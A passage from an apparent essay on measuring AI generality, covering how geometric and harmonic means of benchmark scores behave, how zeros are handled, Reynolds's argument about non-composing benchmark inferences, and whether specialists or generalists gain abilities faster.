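The range of exponents largely determines the result. Exponents from −1 up to 1 reward balance, except 1 itself, which is neutral. Fourati chose the range for that reason, so the low scores can't be evidence that balance matters. Someone more interested in discovery could choose an exponent of 2, which rewards peaks and gives GPT-4 38% and GPT-5 65% on the scores in the earlier table.

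The measure also depends heavily on how it handles zeros. GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories would make its geometric mean zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks, which gives the 16% in the table. Using a hundredth instead would give about 39%, and using a trillionth would give about 4%. Nobody has measured whether GPT-5's ability to store memories is closer to a hundredth or a millionth of a person's, and the difference would not matter in practice.

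For the same reason, a small improvement in the worst domain raises the geometric mean a lot. Fourati simulates a model that scores 30% for storing memories and otherwise matches GPT-5. Its ordinary average is only three points higher than GPT-5's, but by the formula its geometric mean rises from 16% to more than 50%. Raising GPT-5's speed score from 30% to 60% instead would add about one point to the geometric mean. Giving the worst domain this much weight seems reasonable for an assistant that has to remember its instructions from week to week, but excessive for one that only answers separate questions.

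Fourati also applies the method to 17 benchmarks on which Google compared several models in late 2025. The scores of two of those models show how much the choice of exponent can matter even when no score is zero.

| | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks on which it beat the other | 13 | 4 |
| Ordinary average | 58% | 57% |
| Geometric mean | 40% | 42% |
| Harmonic mean | 11% | 17% |

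GPT-5.1 has the higher ordinary average, but Claude scores higher on the stricter means. One reason is that GPT-5.1 scored only 3.5% on a test of understanding computer screens, while Claude scored 36.2%. That difference in ability might matter to an office that wants a model to operate its software. But the harmonic mean also depends heavily on a very hard mathematics test, on which GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude 1.6%. If GPT-5.1 had also scored 1.6%, its harmonic mean would have risen from 11% to 14%, even though both models would still have failed nearly all the problems.

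### Whether one score can make up for another

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) separates several questions that are easy to confuse when choosing an exponent. One is whether equal differences on two scales mean the same thing (commensurability). Marking both law and mathematics from 0 to 100 doesn't make five points in law worth five points in mathematics. Fourati's measure changes how far strengths can make up for weaknesses, but it still depends on comparing scores from different domains.

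Whether good results in one area can make up for bad results in another depends on the intended use. Reynolds accepts that a plain average may be good enough to describe results, but not to approve a system for work where certain failures are unacceptable. His example is a law firm that wants an AI to draft memos on two kinds of employment question, with a lawyer reviewing each draft. The firm will accept serious defects in no more than 3% of the final memos. In his invented results, the defect rate is 0.5% for questions about termination clauses and 9% for those about notice periods.

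If 90% of the firm's questions concerned termination clauses, the overall defect rate would be 1.35%. The firm would approve the system for both uses if it went by that average, and reject it for both if it went by the worse result. It can make the sensible decision, to use the system for termination clauses but not for notice periods, only if it keeps the two results separate. A system's gaps do less harm when its users can choose where to use it.

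Averages can also hide losses. Reynolds describes an experiment in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median net change in score was less than one percentage point, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. In the median comparison, scores on individual questions moved by an average of nearly seven points. A firm that updates its AI could see the same average score and still lose an ability that a whole process depends on.

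Reynolds's last question is whether a score supports predictions about new cases. Fourati defends the new measure partly by comparing its scores with those from harder tests. GPT-5 scores 24% on the new measure, close to the 10% to 18% that versions of it scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. GPT-4 scores 7%, close to its 6% on a difficult reasoning test. These matches are weak evidence, because the percentages measure different things and a different replacement for zero would have changed the measure. A better test would be whether the measure predicts which of many models succeed at new jobs that require several abilities at once.

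A strict mean also depends more than an average does on how we divide up circumstances. GPT-5 scored 70% for reasoning about new problems, but it scored zero on one of the smaller skills in that domain, adapting to changed rules. When Fourati takes a geometric mean of the smaller skills, the domain score falls to 19% or 5%, depending on the weights. Splitting a domain into smaller skills doesn't change a weighted average if the weights still add up to the same amount, but it can sharply lower a strict mean because a finer list is more likely to contain a zero.

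### Solving the easy tasks first

The 2021 paper that introduced measured generality contains a more general argument for balance. If an agent with limited resources faces equally likely tasks, and harder tasks require more resources, the agent succeeds most often by solving all the easy tasks before using any resources on the hard ones.

Suppose an agent has 15 units of resources and faces ten tasks, the easiest requiring 1 unit, the next 2, and so on up to 10. It can solve the five easiest, because 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. If it starts with the hardest, it can solve only that one and the task that requires 5 units. The paper suggests that evolution may favour general abilities for this reason. If three situations are equally common and equally rewarding, an animal that can cope with the two easier ones should do better than one that can cope only with the hardest.

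The argument fails if the tasks differ enough in value. With 15 units, the agent could solve the hardest task and two easy ones, such as those of difficulty 1 and 4. This is better than solving the five easiest if the hardest task is worth more than the three easy ones it replaces, as it might be in medicine or mathematics. Easy tasks may also be worth very little because somebody else has already solved them.

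The argument also assumes that each task requires separate effort. If one difficult method solves six hard problems, an agent that learns it may solve more tasks than one that starts with the easy ones. Because the argument counts successes, a better solution to a task the agent has already solved adds nothing to the total. The argument therefore supports solving easy tasks before hard ones more directly than it supports favoring coverage over quality.

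### Using one ability to gain others

So far the two profiles have stayed fixed after the period of practice, but one ability can help produce another. Bostrom distinguishes what a superintelligence can do directly from what it can do after creating other abilities or systems. *Superintelligence 5* summarises these as its "direct reach" and "indirect reach". Each of his three forms of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so they all have the same indirect reach, although each is directly better at different tasks.

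If this is right, a mind that excels at research might do well to deepen that ability first and use it to fill the gaps later. Suppose C is skill at research, and anyone at level 3 in it can raise one weak skill by a level each year. The person who deepened C and D starts at 0, 1, 3, 3 and could reach 2, 2, 3, 3 after three years. The person who filled the gap stays at 2, 1, 2, 2. The first person has the higher average after one year and the higher minimum after three.

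The example assumes that the researcher can do research without A. If A were long-term memory or the ability to cooperate, a researcher at level 0 in A might never complete a project. Research is partly a job in which every step must succeed, so a mind may need to fill certain gaps before it can use its strengths to fill the rest. If Lenat and Feigenbaum's breadth hypothesis is correct, a mind may also need wide knowledge to do research well.

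Existing organisations are a reason for caution about how quickly this could happen. A commenter in the same thread observed that the usual arguments for rapid self-improvement don't involve software, so they seem to apply equally to companies and other groups that can already do more than any individual. Such groups do improve themselves, but they haven't become vastly more intelligent within a few years. Anyone who expects an AI to do so has to explain why it would differ. One possible explanation is that developers can copy and edit software much more easily than a company can change its employees, but this wouldn't speed up slow real-world tests such as clinical trials.

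Indirect reach also works in the other direction, since a broad mind can use its knowledge to become a better specialist. So the order in which a mind gains its abilities may matter little in the very long run, but it matters much more when there is a deadline. In the example, an employer who needs all four skills this year should still hire the person who filled the gap, even though the researcher would be better for a ten-year project.
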